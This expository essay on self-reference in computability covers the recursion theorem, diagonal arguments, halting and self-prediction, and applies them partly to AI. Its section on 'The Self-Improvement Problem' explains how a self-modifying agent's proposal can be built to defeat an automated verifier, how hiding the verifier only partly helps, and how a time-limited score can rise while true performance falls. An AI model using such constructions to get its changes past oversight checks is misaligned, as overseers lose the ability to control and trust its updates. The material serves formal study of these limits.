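Suppose a universe consists only of a running universal Turing machine. A short rule gives each state from the one before, so this universe is easy to simulate. Yet no program can tell, for every starting tape, whether the machine will ever halt, and any sound formal theory whose axioms a program can list leaves some of these questions unanswered. The simulation doesn't have to answer them, since it simply keeps running for as long as the machine does.

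An argument from Gödel's theorem to the impossibility of simulating the universe therefore needs another premise, such as that the state of the universe at some definite time can't be computed. That premise implies the conclusion without Gödel's theorem. The theorem doesn't imply the premise either, because it also applies to theories about a universe whose state can be computed at every time.

### What the source code leaves out

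Kleene's recursion theorem gives a program access to its own text, but a complete self-model would also include the program's current state. If a program counts the visitors to a museum, for example, its text stays the same while the count changes. The count is stored in the program's memory, along with everything else that depends on what has happened since the program started.

If the program makes no random choices and starts from a known state, its text and a complete record of its inputs determine the state of its memory. It can therefore keep the record and work out the state it was in when the record ended, but by the time it has the answer, it is in a different state.

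A program can't, in general, store an exact description of its whole memory in part of that memory. A memory of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. If the program sets aside 500 of those bits for the description, they can take only 2⁵⁰⁰ values, so many different states must share a description. The program can still describe its memory exactly if the memory is regular enough, for instance if it is mostly blank. The same limit applies to systems that don't model themselves, such as a camera photographing a scene with more detail than its memory can hold.

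The text also omits the state of the outside world. In Wolpert's proof, the program e receives x, the starting state of the environment, as an input. The theorem covers what e will do with x, but not how anyone could obtain x. If the laptop's owner enters the wrong position for a chair, the laptop will accurately simulate a universe that began with the chair in that position.

### Being given a description and finding one

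Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, call a system's description of itself "passive" if an outside agent supplies it and "active" if the system gets it by examining itself. They trace this distinction to von Neumann. A finite system can contain a complete passive description of itself and use it to simulate itself, but in general it can't obtain a complete description by examining itself.

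The first of their two reasons is that no method can infer every program's rule from its behaviour. A program that has printed a million zeros may be written to print zeros forever or to print a 1 next, and its behaviour so far would be the same in both cases.

The second reason, which they call computational complementarity, is that examining a system can change it. For example, a box might have two buttons, a lamp and three possible internal states. Button A lights the lamp if the box is in state 1, and button B lights it if the box is in state 2. Pressing either button also puts the box into state 1. If someone presses A and the lamp stays dark, the box was in state 2 or 3, but it is now in state 1 and no further test can reveal which. Starting with B would likewise have left states 1 and 3 indistinguishable. With several identical boxes in the same state, the tester could press A on one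 and B on another, but a system that examines itself has only one copy to test.

The two obstacles apply to a system that has to work out its program or its state from its behaviour. Case's robot instead finds its own design by inspection, because the mirror shows it its whole mechanism. A program with permission to read its own file can do the same.

Programs built by Kleene's method have passive descriptions of themselves. Each program computes its own text from a quoted passage that its programmer put there, and the result is correct because the programmer built the program correctly. The program can't check this from the quoted passage alone. For example, the CliqueBot with a comment at the end has a description of itself that omits the comment, and it can't discover the mistake by comparing that description with an opponent's text.

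A system might even have a perfect description that it can't read. Wolpert considers a simulation that runs under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. If we were simulating our own universe this way and lost the key, the simulation would still be exact, but reading the results would take an enormous amount of computation.

### From "such a program exists" to "this system has one"

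Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to ask when an AI system can keep improving itself without human help. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it begins with a complete description of itself and the machinery to use it, a condition they call the "introspection threshold". In their judgement, the evidence doesn't show that current language models have crossed this threshold. They state that this judgement doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem, which establishes only that a self-simulating program exists.

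A tiny example shows how large this gap is. The program `print(5)` has eight characters and no access to its own text. Kleene's theorem provides another program that prints 5 and also holds its own text:

```
s='s=%r;t=s%%s;print(5)';t=s%s;print(5)
```

If we treat a language model's weights and the software that runs them as one long program, the recursion theorem guarantees that some other program behaves identically and can also compute its own text. This implies nothing new about the original program.

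Zhang and colleagues fill the gap with assumptions. Their formal model begins with programs in a "standard form", and one of its axioms is that running such a program recovers its complete source code. They then offer a theorem in the other direction, which says that if a system can make any chosen change to any part of itself, and nobody supplies it with its own code, it must contain a description of itself and an interpreter for that description. In the proof, they consider the change that alters nothing. To make that change, the system must produce its entire source code, so it must be able to describe itself completely.

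This step depends on how the system makes changes. If it has to write out a whole new version of itself each time, as another of their axioms requires, then making no change means writing out an exact copy. But a program that edits its file in place can replace the character at position 500 without reading or copying any of the others, and it makes no change by leaving the file alone. Their definition of self-modification also counts the system's current source code among the data it can already use. The theorem therefore assumes much of the self-access it is supposed to derive.

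They also expect a language model's description of its own weights to be approximate, because weights are numbers rather than symbols, with errors that accumulate as the model repeatedly modifies itself. This would apply to a network that had to reproduce its weights through its own calculations, but not to the file that stores them. That file is a finite string of bits, so a program can copy it exactly, and Kleene's theorem covers it like any other text.

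Their point about access is more convincing. They find no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights, which are also far too large to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A model with access to the file could work around the size by looking up one part at a time, much as Wentworth's machine evaluates its model only where a question requires it, but somebody has to provide that access. Zhang and colleagues agree that a system that receives its own code from outside doesn't need a built-in description, though they then regard its self-modification as dependent on outside help.

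Models without access to their weights might still learn something about themselves by inspection, but the evidence that Zhang and colleagues review is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour on new cases better than a second model trained to make the same predictions, which suggests that the first model had information the second lacked. Song and colleagues tested 21 language models and found no such advantage. The apparent self-knowledge in their tests reflected how similar the models were to one another.

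Song and colleagues proposed that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably or more easily than an outside observer could. A model that read its own weights from a disk would fail this test, despite having a complete description of itself, because an engineer could read the same file just as easily.

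## What do the diagonal arguments of Cantor, Turing and Lawvere share?

A program can hold its own source code, and a finite model can cover the world that contains it. The proofs that other tasks are impossible nearly all use one method, the diagonal argument. It applies each item of a list to itself and alters the result, which builds something the list lacks. A table of nine entries is enough to show it:

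| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| row 2 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

The diagonal, in bold, is 0, 1, 0. Swapping zeros and ones gives 1, 0, 1, which is not a row of the table because it differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1 and from row 2 in column 2.

Counting also shows that rows are missing, since there are eight possible rows and the table has three. But the diagonal produces a particular missing row, and it works on infinite tables, where counting is no help. Adding that row doesn't complete the table. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, points out that the argument tests every new row at its own diagonal entry. If 1, 0, 1 becomes row 3, the table needs a column 3, and flipping the four entries on the new diagonal gives another missing row.

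Georg Cantor published the argument in 1891. One of his tables had a row and a column for every real number from 0 to 1, so its rows could not all be written out, even in an infinite list. Each row assigns 0 or 1 to every real number in that range, and so picks out a set of them. The flipped diagonal picks out a set that no row does. So there are more sets of real numbers than real numbers, and the same reasoning shows that any collection has more subsets than members.

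### The theorem behind the table

In 1969 William Lawvere published a theorem that covers Cantor's argument and many others. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates it for ordinary sets and functions.

Let T and Y be any sets. Suppose a table has a row and a column for each member of T, and its entry in row t and column x is f(t, x), a member of Y. Row t represents a function g from T to Y if f(t, x) = g(x) for every x in T. Let α be a function from Y to itself. In the small table, Y is {0, 1} and α swaps 0 and 1.

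The theorem says that if α has no fixed point, then no row represents the function g(t) = α(f(t, t)).

To prove it, suppose that row r represents g. Then f(r, r) = g(r), and g(r) = α(f(r, r)) by the definition of g. So α would map f(r, r) to itself, but α has no fixed point.

The argument works for any g that differs from every row somewhere, so the diagonal is only a convenience. In the small table we could instead flip column 1 of row 0, column 2 of row 1 and column 0 of row 2 to get 0, 0, 1, which is also a missing row. Yanofsky proves a version of the theorem that allows this and asks, without answering, whether self-reference plays a role. It seems to play none in a bare table, because a row number that matches a column number doesn't refer to anything. Self-reference comes in when the rows are programs and the columns are the texts of programs, so that a diagonal entry is what a program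 does with its own text.

The same proof also works in the other direction. Suppose every function from T to Y has a row that represents it. Then every α has a fixed point, because some row r represents g(t) = α(f(t, t)), and the two equations above show that α maps f(r, r) to itself. Lawvere stated the theorem in this form. In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, a reprint of the 1969 paper with a new commentary, Lawvere (2006) calls the diagonal argument "just the contrapositive" of the theorem and says the paper's original aim was to demystify Gödel's and Tarski's theorems.

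If "every function" means every function between two sets, the positive form has almost no content. Higuchi shows that the positive form's assumption holds only if T has at least one member and Y has exactly one. If Y has two or more members, some α has no fixed point. For this reason, *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) says that the theorem must be read as an impossibility result for sets.

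The positive form becomes useful when we consider only some functions, such as the computable ones. Lawvere therefore used category theory, which studies collections of objects and the permitted maps between them. If fewer maps are permitted, the rows have fewer functions to represent, and there are fewer α's that might lack a fixed point. As Yanofsky notes, the proof only needs the rows to represent the altered diagonal g, rather than every permitted function.

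### From Cantor to the recursion theorem

Cantor's theorem follows from the impossibility form when α swaps 0 and 1. The positive form gives Rogers's version of the recursion theorem: for every total computable h, some program e behaves exactly like the program h(e).

Here each entry of the table is a program. Let E(t, x) be a program that takes an input y and runs program t on x. If that run halts with output v, E(t, x) then runs v as a program on y. The s-m-n theorem lets us compute the text of E(t, x) even if t never halts on x.

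We apply h to the diagonal entries E(x, x). Since h(E(x, x)) is a total computable function of x, some program b computes it. By the definition of E, the program E(b, x) then behaves exactly like h(E(x, x)) for every x. When x = b, E(b, b) behaves exactly like h(E(b, b)), so the theorem holds with e = E(b, b).

This argument differs from Cantor's in what counts as equal. The function h(e) = e + 1 has no fixed point among numbers, so it would give a contradiction under strict equality. Here, two indices count as equal if their programs behave the same way, so h instead shows that any such numbering of programs has two consecutive numbers, e and e + 1, whose programs compute the same function. Higuchi uses this result as an example.

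Fitting the recursion theorem into the scheme takes some care, though. Yanofsky takes Y to be the set of computable functions and lets α send the function computed by program n to the function computed by program h(n). This α may not be well defined, because h can send two programs that compute the same function to programs that compute different ones. For example, h might turn each program into one that prints the original's length, so that padding a program changes the result. The proof above avoids this by applying h to program texts and comparing behaviour only at the end.

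### Why the universal machine survives

Programs form a list, and a universal machine can run any program on it. This seems to give the kind of table that a diagonal argument should rule out. SamEisenstat (2017) remarks in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* that before Turing, one could reasonably have doubted that a universal computable function was possible.

Let u(i, n) be the result of running program i on input n, and let g(n) ≃ u(n, n) + 1. A program can compute g by running the universal machine and adding 1, so g has an index, i. Then:

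g(i) ≃ u(i, i) + 1 ≃ g(i) + 1.

No number equals itself plus 1, so the equation shows only that g(i) is undefined. On input i, program i runs its own code on the same input, so it never gets to the addition.

In terms of Lawvere's theorem, "no value" has joined the set of possible results. It is a fixed point of adding 1.

No total computable function u can have every total computable function among its rows. If one did, g(n) = u(n, n) + 1 would also be total and computable, so it would be some row i of u. Then g(i) = u(i, i) + 1 = g(i) + 1, which is impossible because g(i) is defined.

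It follows that a programming language in which every program halts can't contain its own interpreter, provided it can copy an input and add 1. This limit applies to the loop-free language TINY and to much richer languages whose programs all halt. Chooser, the agent that picks between two bills, has to halt on every observation it can meet. If its designer guarantees this by writing it in a language whose programs always halt, then Chooser can't contain an interpreter for that language. If its language includes a universal machine, then some programs in the language run forever, and the designer needs another reason to believe that Chooser will always halt.

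This escape helped persuade Stephen Kleene that the definition of computability was right. In *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, Kleene (1981) recalls that his teacher Alonzo Church proposed that a certain formal system captured everything that can be calculated, and that he tried to refute Church by diagonalising out of the system. Kleene soon saw that no calculation could carry out the diagonal step, and he became a supporter overnight. Partial functions first appeared explicitly in computability theory in Kleene's 1938 paper, which also contains the recursion theorem.

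We can fill the gaps by letting k(n) be u(n, n) + 1 where u(n, n) has a value, and 0 where it doesn't. Now k is total, and it differs from the function that each program i computes at input i, so no program computes k. But if a program could decide, for every n, whether u(n, n) has a value, we could use it to compute k. So no such program exists.

### Halting and Rice's theorem, by self-reference

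This argument proves that the halting problem is undecidable, and Turing's 1936 paper contains a closely related argument. Kleene's recursion theorem gives another proof, in which the program that produces the contradiction is easier to see.

Suppose a program H always halts, and returns 1 if program p halts on input x and 0 if it doesn't. Kleene's theorem then gives a program e that, on every input x, obtains its own text and runs H on e and x. It then loops forever if H returns 1 and halts if H returns 0. So H gives the wrong answer about e for every x.

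This proof uses the existence of quines to show that halting is undecidable, although the two facts seemed to conflict at the outset. H fails on program e because e can obtain its own source code. If programs couldn't do this, the proof would need another way to connect e's behaviour with what H returns about e.

The argument does not rule out correct answers in individual cases. For a given program and input, either `print(0)` or `print(1)` gives the correct answer, even if we don't know which. We can also add a line to H that returns the right answer for this particular e, but the repaired program has a different text and fails on another program. So the argument does not prevent Chooser from containing a correct proof that Chooser halts.

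Now suppose that H never returns a wrong answer but may run forever. It can't return 1 for e, because e would then loop, and it can't return 0, because e would then stop. H must therefore run forever on e, and e also runs forever, waiting for H's result. We can work out that e never halts, but H never returns that answer.

The same method proves Rice's theorem, which Wolpert applied to universes. Take any property that some computable functions have and others lack. Let program a compute a function with the property, and program b a function without it. Suppose a program D always halts and correctly decides whether any given program's function has the property. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text and runs D on it. If D returns "yes", the program then behaves like b, and if D returns "no", it behaves like a, so D is wrong about the program in both cases.

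So no program can decide, for every agent, whether that agent always takes the ten-dollar bill. Higuchi's example is deciding whether a program returns zero on every input. D's wrong answer follows from the construction and not from how hard the property is to check, so the argument applies even to problems like these, which sound simpler than halting.

Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, so it doesn't rule out deciding other properties. For example, a program can easily decide whether another program's text contains a particular character. It can also decide whether another program halts on input 0 within 1,000 steps. That is a property of the program's behaviour but not of its function, because two programs may compute the same function at different speeds.

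### A verifier for replacement agents

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies these tools to an agent that proposes changes to itself, where an automatic check decides whether each change goes ahead. The paper represents this check, which might be a set of tests, a reward model or an automated reviewer, as a total computable function V(p, q) that returns 1 to approve replacing agent p with agent q and 0 to reject the change.

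In the main example, an agent scores 1 if its program halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. An agent q is an improvement on an agent p if q scores higher. V is sound if it approves only improvements and complete if it approves all of them.

Their first theorem is that no V is both sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that it scores 0. Kleene's theorem provides a program q that computes V(p, q), then outputs 0 if V approves q and 1 if it rejects q. If V approves q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement on p, so V isn't sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V isn't complete.

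Moser and colleagues show that the theorem holds for any score that depends only on the function an agent computes, as long as one computable function scores higher than another. The theorem could fail if the score depended on the agent's text. For instance, if "better" means "shorter", V only has to compare two lengths.

They acknowledge that the mathematics is classical and that, for a fixed p, the theorem comes close to restating Rice's. Their second theorem goes further from Rice's because it concerns a task that looks easier. A searcher receives the agent p and the text of a program that generates an endless list of proposals. It has to return one improvement if the list contains any, but it doesn't have to judge every proposal, and it may report that it found none.

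No searcher that always halts can do this for every list. In the proof, the list begins with a program q and continues with p repeated forever. The program q runs the searcher on this list. If the searcher picks q, then q outputs 0, which makes it worthless. Otherwise q outputs 1, which makes it the improvement that the searcher should have picked. The list contains q and q refers to the list, so the proof needs Kleene's theorem to construct them together.

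Letting the verifier use randomness doesn't help. Suppose V flips coins, halts however the coins land, and is wrong with probability at most one third on any pair. A deterministic program could try every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability that V approves, and approve if it is at least one half. That program would always be right, which the first theorem rules out.

Hiding V from the agent that writes the proposals doesn't remove the defeating q, so the claim that V is right about every pair is still false. But an agent that can't read V has no obvious way to write q. Moser and colleagues describe secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker, and say this defence weakens as the attacker sees more of V's decisions.

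*The Self-Improvement Problem* presents the result as a formal version of something engineers already see, in which a system learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of getting better. The theorem doesn't fully support this reading, because it only requires q to exist and doesn't show how often such proposals would turn up. A verifier that fails only on programs built to contradict it might work very well. A verifier can also be hopeless on ordinary proposals for reasons unrelated to self-reference.

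The theorems assume that V is a computable procedure, so they also don't cover a verifier that consults a person. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to base decisions on something outside the automated loop. However, although the theorems don't rule out such a verifier, they don't show that the person will judge correctly.

### What a partial or cautious verifier can do

Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. The interesting verifiers approve some inputs and reject others.

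One option is to drop the requirement that the verifier always halts. Suppose we know that p outputs 0 on input 0, and let the verifier run q on input 0 and approve it if it outputs 1. This verifier never approves a bad replacement and eventually approves every good one, but if q runs forever, so does the verifier, and it never rejects q. The program q from the first theorem doesn't make this verifier err. That program runs the verifier, which runs q, which runs the verifier again, so q never outputs anything and scores 0, and the verifier is correct not to approve it.

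Another option is for the verifier to accept q only if the proposer supplies a valid proof that q scores higher than p, and to reject it otherwise. Checking a finished proof always ends, so this verifier is total, and it is sound if its proof system is sound. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself, uses this approach.

A program can list all the pairs (p, q) that a proof-checking verifier would accept by going through every possible proof, but no program can list exactly the pairs in which q improves on p. Moser and colleagues conclude that any such verifier misses infinitely many improvements.

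With their simple score, improvements are missed only because the old agent's score may have no proof. If the new agent q outputs 1, a record of its run proves it. But the old agent p might score 0 because it runs forever, and the proof system may be unable to prove that it does. If we already know that p halted with the wrong output, a reasonable proof system can prove every genuine improvement on p. For more demanding scores, such as being correct on every input, the new agent's score may also have no proof.

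### Setting a time limit

The approach already used in practice is to limit everything. An agent scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps T, and the number of proposals to examine and the time allowed for generating each one are also fixed. A searcher can then try every proposal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows in its third theorem that this searcher always halts, returns only improvements, and finds one whenever the limits allow, where "improvement" means a higher score under the time limit.

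The defeating program q fails here. To contradict the searcher, q would have to run it, and the searcher runs q for up to T steps. No program can finish a step-by-step simulation of its own complete run, so q runs out of time and scores 0, and the searcher correctly passes it over. The limits can vary with p and the list of proposals, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

This success concerns the limited score, which may not be the one we care about. Moser and colleagues give an example in which the limited score rises while the true score falls. The first agent gets all ten tasks right, but too slowly for the time limit, so its limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. Its successor gets one task right quickly, eight right slowly and one wrong, for a limited score of 1 and a true score of 9. Each further replacement makes one more task fast and one more wrong. After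 five replacements, the limited score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5, even though the verifier made no mistakes.

No agent in this example refers to itself or tries to deceive anyone. A time limit blocks the diagonal argument but does not solve this problem. Occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal the loss, because slow correct answers would count again.

### Three questions to ask of a diagonal argument

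The proof needs only one function, the altered diagonal, so an impossibility claim about a system depends on whether the system has to handle that function. If the verifier V has to judge every program, then q is among them. If the only permitted updates change a few numerical settings, q may not be expressible, and then the theorem doesn't apply to that verifier. Someone who claims that an agent can't model itself should likewise be able to name the function that the model fails to cover and explain why the agent needs it.

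Richard's paradox shows how easy it is to assume, without noticing, that those functions are total. The paradox starts with an ordered list of all English sentences that describe a real number between 0 and 1. We can then define a number whose nth digit is nine minus the nth digit of the nth number described. It differs from every number on the list, but we have just described it in an English sentence, which should be on the list too. Yanofsky fits this into the scheme, with α(d) = 9 − d, and admits that he doesn't know why the paradox remains.

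The contradiction probably comes from assuming that we can pick out the sentences that succeed in describing a number. This resembles picking out the programs that always halt, which no program can do in general. If we instead keep every sentence that looks like a description, the paradoxical one is also on the list, say in 500th place. The 500th digit of the number it describes would then have to equal nine minus itself. No digit does, so the sentence fails to fix that digit, just as g has no value at i. This doesn't settle what "describes" means in English.

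Some systems don't permit an altering map α, even one as simple as flipping a bit. Higuchi describes one in which sets of numbers act on other sets. Each number in a set codes an instruction, such as "always output 4" or "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". Given {1}, a set with these two instructions produces {4}, and given {1, 2} it produces {4, 7}. Adding to the input can add outputs but never removes any.

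In this system, a set can act on itself and every permitted operation has a set of instructions that represents it, so by Lawvere's theorem each one has a fixed point. For example, the operation that adds 1 to every member of a set and then includes 0 leaves the set of all natural numbers unchanged. Cantor's argument would need the operation that replaces a set with everything outside it. That operation removes members from its output as the input grows, so no set of instructions can represent it. Restricting an agent's outputs to probabilities that change continuously would also exclude a sudden flip.

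## Can an agent predict its own next action?

Suppose that Chooser, the agent that picks between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, reads a prediction of its choice before it makes one. The prediction is either 5 or 10, and so is the choice. That leaves four ways in which the choice can depend on the prediction:

| How Chooser uses the prediction | Choice if the prediction is 5 | Choice if the prediction is 10 | Correct predictions |
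|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it | 5 | 10 | 5 and 10 |
| Ignores it and takes the five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ignores it and takes the ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Does the opposite | 10 | 5 | none |

A prediction that Chooser reads is correct only if Chooser responds by doing what it predicts. Such a prediction is called a fixed point. Chooser's action can depend on the prediction in four ways, and three of them have a fixed point. For example, if Chooser always takes the ten, telling it so doesn't change its action. There is no fixed point if Chooser always does the opposite of what it reads, which is the swap of zeros and ones from Cantor's argument with 5 and 10 in their place.

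If Chooser follows the prediction, either prediction would come true, so whoever writes the prediction makes the choice. If that person writes 5, the prediction is correct and costs Chooser five dollars.

With n possible actions, an agent's action can depend on the announced prediction in nⁿ ways. Of these, (n − 1)ⁿ have no fixed point, meaning that no prediction would be correct once announced. The share without a fixed point is 1 in 4 for two actions, 8 in 27 for three and about 35 percent for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37 percent, as n grows. Most dependences therefore allow at least one correct announced prediction, but the predictor still has to find it.

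Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, discusses Herbert Simon's result that when a prediction is a number on a continuous scale, such as a candidate's share of the vote, a pollster can sometimes publish an exact forecast and be right, even though the forecast changes the vote. Suppose some voters drift towards the underdog, so that a candidate gets 66 percent minus a fifth of the published figure. A pollster who publishes 66 will be wrong, because the candidate will then get 52.8. The correct forecast is 55, a fixed point, since 66 − 11 = 55. Scriven objects that voters may react abruptly when the forecast winner changes. If the candidate gets 45 percent whenever the published figure is above 50, and 55 percent otherwise, then every published figure is wrong.

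### Following a prediction and defying it

Let P be a program that takes another program's text p and an observation y, and returns 5 or 10 as its prediction of what program p will output. By Kleene's theorem, there are programs with indices e and d such that, for every y:

- φ_e(y) ≃ P(e, y)
- φ_d(y) ≃ 15 − P(d, y)

Both programs obtain their own text and run P on it. Program e, called Follower, then outputs the number that P predicted. Program d, called Defier, subtracts the prediction from 15, so it outputs 10 if P predicted 5 and 5 if P predicted 10. Defier is a counterpredictive program, one that obtains a prediction of its own action and then does something else.

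P can be very bad at its job. Suppose it ignores the observation, counts the characters in the program's text, and predicts 10 if the number is odd and 5 if it is even. In Python, `5+5*(len(t)&1)` computes this prediction for a text t. Here is Follower, with an added command that announces the prediction before the choice:

```
s='s=%r;t=s%%s;p=5+5*(len(t)&1);print(p,p)';t=s%s;p=5+5*(len(t)&1);print(p,p)
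```

And here is Defier:

```
s='s=%r;t=s%%s;p=5+5*(len(t)&1);print(p,15-p)';t=s%s;p=5+5*(len(t)&1);print(p,15-p)
```

Follower has 77 characters and Defier has 83, so P predicts 10 for both. Follower prints `10 10` and Defier prints `10 5`.

P predicts Follower's action correctly, even though counting characters is a hopeless way to find out what a program does. Follower's announcement is true because Follower then does what it announced. An agent could therefore have a perfect record of self-prediction without ever analysing its own code. Improving P wouldn't help with Defier, because Kleene's theorem supplies a new Defier that the improved P gets wrong.

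This P always returns a prediction, but another predictor might run forever on the Defier built for it. That Defier would then wait forever and take neither bill. So every predictor either gets its own Defier wrong or never returns a prediction for it.

A predictor might also return "don't know". Suppose Defier takes the ten unless P returns 10, in which case it takes the five. If P returns "don't know", it hasn't made a false prediction, and anyone who knows P's answer can work out that Defier will take the ten. Only P can't correctly predict this, because if it returned 10, Defier would take the five.

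### One predictor or all of them

As with halting, every predictor fails on some program, but another predictor may be right about that program. For example, a trivial predictor that always returns 5 is right about the 83-character Defier. Scriven compares his argument to Gödel's theorem on this point, because a strengthened theory still has statements it can't prove.

Scriven also notes that someone with n options can prove at most n − 1 different predictions wrong. If one person tells Chooser that it will take the five and another says the ten, Chooser has to prove one of them right.

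Defier can even predict itself. If we add `print(5);` at the start of its task, in both copies, its text still has an odd number of characters. The program then prints 5, then P's prediction of 10, and finally its choice of 5. The first 5 correctly predicts the program's choice, while P's prediction is wrong.

We can easily write a program that always contradicts its own announcements, and it will never announce its choice correctly. But it fails because of the rule we gave it, which other programs don't have to follow. It is a theorem that no predictor is right about every program, but some programs can still predict themselves.

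### False predictions and unfinished ones

When P predicts by counting characters, Defier makes the prediction false. Suppose P is instead a universal machine, which predicts a program's output by running the program. Defier then runs its own code on the same input, and that run never finishes. P never produces a prediction, so Defier never takes a bill. Defier follows the same rule in both cases, and P's method determines whether the prediction is wrong or never appears.

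Suppose Defier now runs P for only a million steps and takes the ten if P hasn't answered by then. The universal machine then predicts Defier correctly. When run separately, it simulates Defier through the million steps, finds that Defier takes the ten, and returns 10. Defier can't use this answer, because reaching it takes more than a million steps. Someone else with a much faster computer could get the answer before Defier acts, as long as Defier doesn't receive it.

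A computer that simulates the room it stands in can get stuck in the same way. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) describes such a room, with a row of dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In the first slot the block props up the last domino, and in the second it lets the domino fall. The computer has to predict whether the last domino will fall and indicate its prediction by moving the block with a mechanical arm. It must use the first slot to predict a fall and the second to predict that the domino will stand, so either prediction will be wrong.

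The computer simulates everything in the room, including itself, moment by moment. To simulate the arm's movement, it has to compute which slot it will choose, but that choice depends on how the simulation ends. If it assumes that the domino will fall, the simulated arm props the domino up, and if it assumes that the domino will stand, the domino falls. Repeating the calculation with each new result makes the prediction alternate forever.

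In a review of Syrakos's paper, Dzhafarov describes a demon that tries to predict whether it will move or stay put in exactly one hour, knowing that it can go against any prediction it makes. He calls the outcome "predictive paralysis" and compares it to the liar paradox. The paralysis affects only the prediction, since the demon still either moves or stays put when the hour ends.

### Getting the answer early

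An agent that doesn't defy predictions may still be too slow to predict its own next action. A program can't finish a step-by-step simulation of its own complete run, and in practice it falls further behind as it runs. If simulating one step takes ten steps, the program has simulated only its first 100 steps after 1,000 steps, and its first 200 after 2,000.

But a prediction only has to give the output. Suppose a program adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, and takes the ten if the total is even and the five if it is odd. The total of the first n numbers is n(n + 1)/2, which here is 500,000,500,000, an even number. The program can use this formula to announce that it will take the ten, then do its million additions and take it. It could also store a short proof that the total is even and check it before it starts adding. (An agent that bases the choice itself on such proofs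 faces other difficulties.)

Syrakos argues that no machine can predict its own complete state unless it is idle. Suppose that at every time t the machine's memory describes its state at time 2t. The state at 2t then includes a description of the state at 4t, which includes a description of the state at 8t, and so on. A finite memory would therefore contain the machine's entire future, which he considers impossible.

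A clock with only an hour hand is a counterexample. Syrakos counts a machine's state as a prediction if it describes a later state under a fixed rule of interpretation, and doubling is such a rule. If the clock starts at twelve, it shows 7 after seven hours. Twice 7 is 14, which is 2 on a clock face, and the hand will point to 2 fourteen hours after the start. Doubling again gives its position after 28 hours. The clock isn't idle, and its future can be described in a small space because its positions follow a simple pattern.

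His argument is stronger when the computation has no such pattern. No general method can find every shortcut, and for many programs the fastest known way to get the output is to run them. So whether Chooser can know its choice early depends on how its decision program works.

The physicist Seth Lloyd has made a similar point about people, arguing that you generally can't find out what you will decide with less computation than it takes to decide. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, replies that the amount of computation is irrelevant, because even if you could simulate your decision quickly, you could use the result to do the opposite. This is true, and a faster method won't help an agent that defies every prediction it gets. But Lloyd's obstacle remains, because even an agent that would go along with a prediction may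 have no way of getting one in time.

### Laplace's predictor and the contrary light bulbs

A universe is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to this intelligence and that it would see the future as clearly as the past.

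In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács (2025) gives a predictor a task adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton. Either a red or a blue bulb will light at noon. At 11:59 the predictor has to press a button of the colour it expects. A simple circuit detects which button it presses and lights the other bulb. The universe is deterministic, and the predictor knows its laws and how the circuit works, yet it can't press the right button. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

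Dorst (2022), in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that perfect predictors and counterpredictive devices can exist in the same universe, so the paradox isn't really a paradox. They can coexist as long as it never happens that a perfect predictor makes a prediction about the device, the device receives the prediction, and the device works properly.

Dorst asks why the combination is impossible. If your future contains a counterpredictive device, what could prevent you from knowing the laws and the initial conditions now and working out the result? He finds an answer in Humeanism, the view that the laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, including the future.

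The four dependences suggest a less ambitious answer. Suppose the predictor must press blue if it can't find a button that gives a correct prediction. It can know that neither button does, that it will therefore press blue, and that the red bulb will light. So it can know what will happen at noon, but it can't express this with the buttons, because pressing red would light the blue bulb.

### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

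Karl Popper started the modern debate in 1950, without using a counterpredictive device. According to Scriven, Popper took seriously the fact that a predicting computer is itself a physical system. According to Takács, Popper argued that such a system can't fully predict its own future, partly for physical reasons and partly because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Popper concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic, but this doesn't follow from a limit on what a system inside the world can predict. For example, Defier's program determines every step it takes, even though P can't predict the result.

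Donald MacKay's argument concerns only predictions that reach the person they are about. In a 1967 lecture, which Takács uses, MacKay supposed that the brain works as mechanically as clockwork and that a computer has all the facts it needs to predict it. Learning the prediction would change the person's brain, so a calculation that leaves out this change may be out of date. The prediction can still be correct, though. Telling someone who always has breakfast that they will have it tomorrow changes their brain slightly but doesn't stop them from having it.

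Scriven wanted a result that didn't depend on anyone revealing a prediction. In his set-up, the person choosing has the same information as the predictor and enough computing power to repeat the predictor's calculation, so they can work out the prediction and then do something else. Scriven concluded that the information can't imply a correct prediction, so the predictor can't make one from it even in secret.

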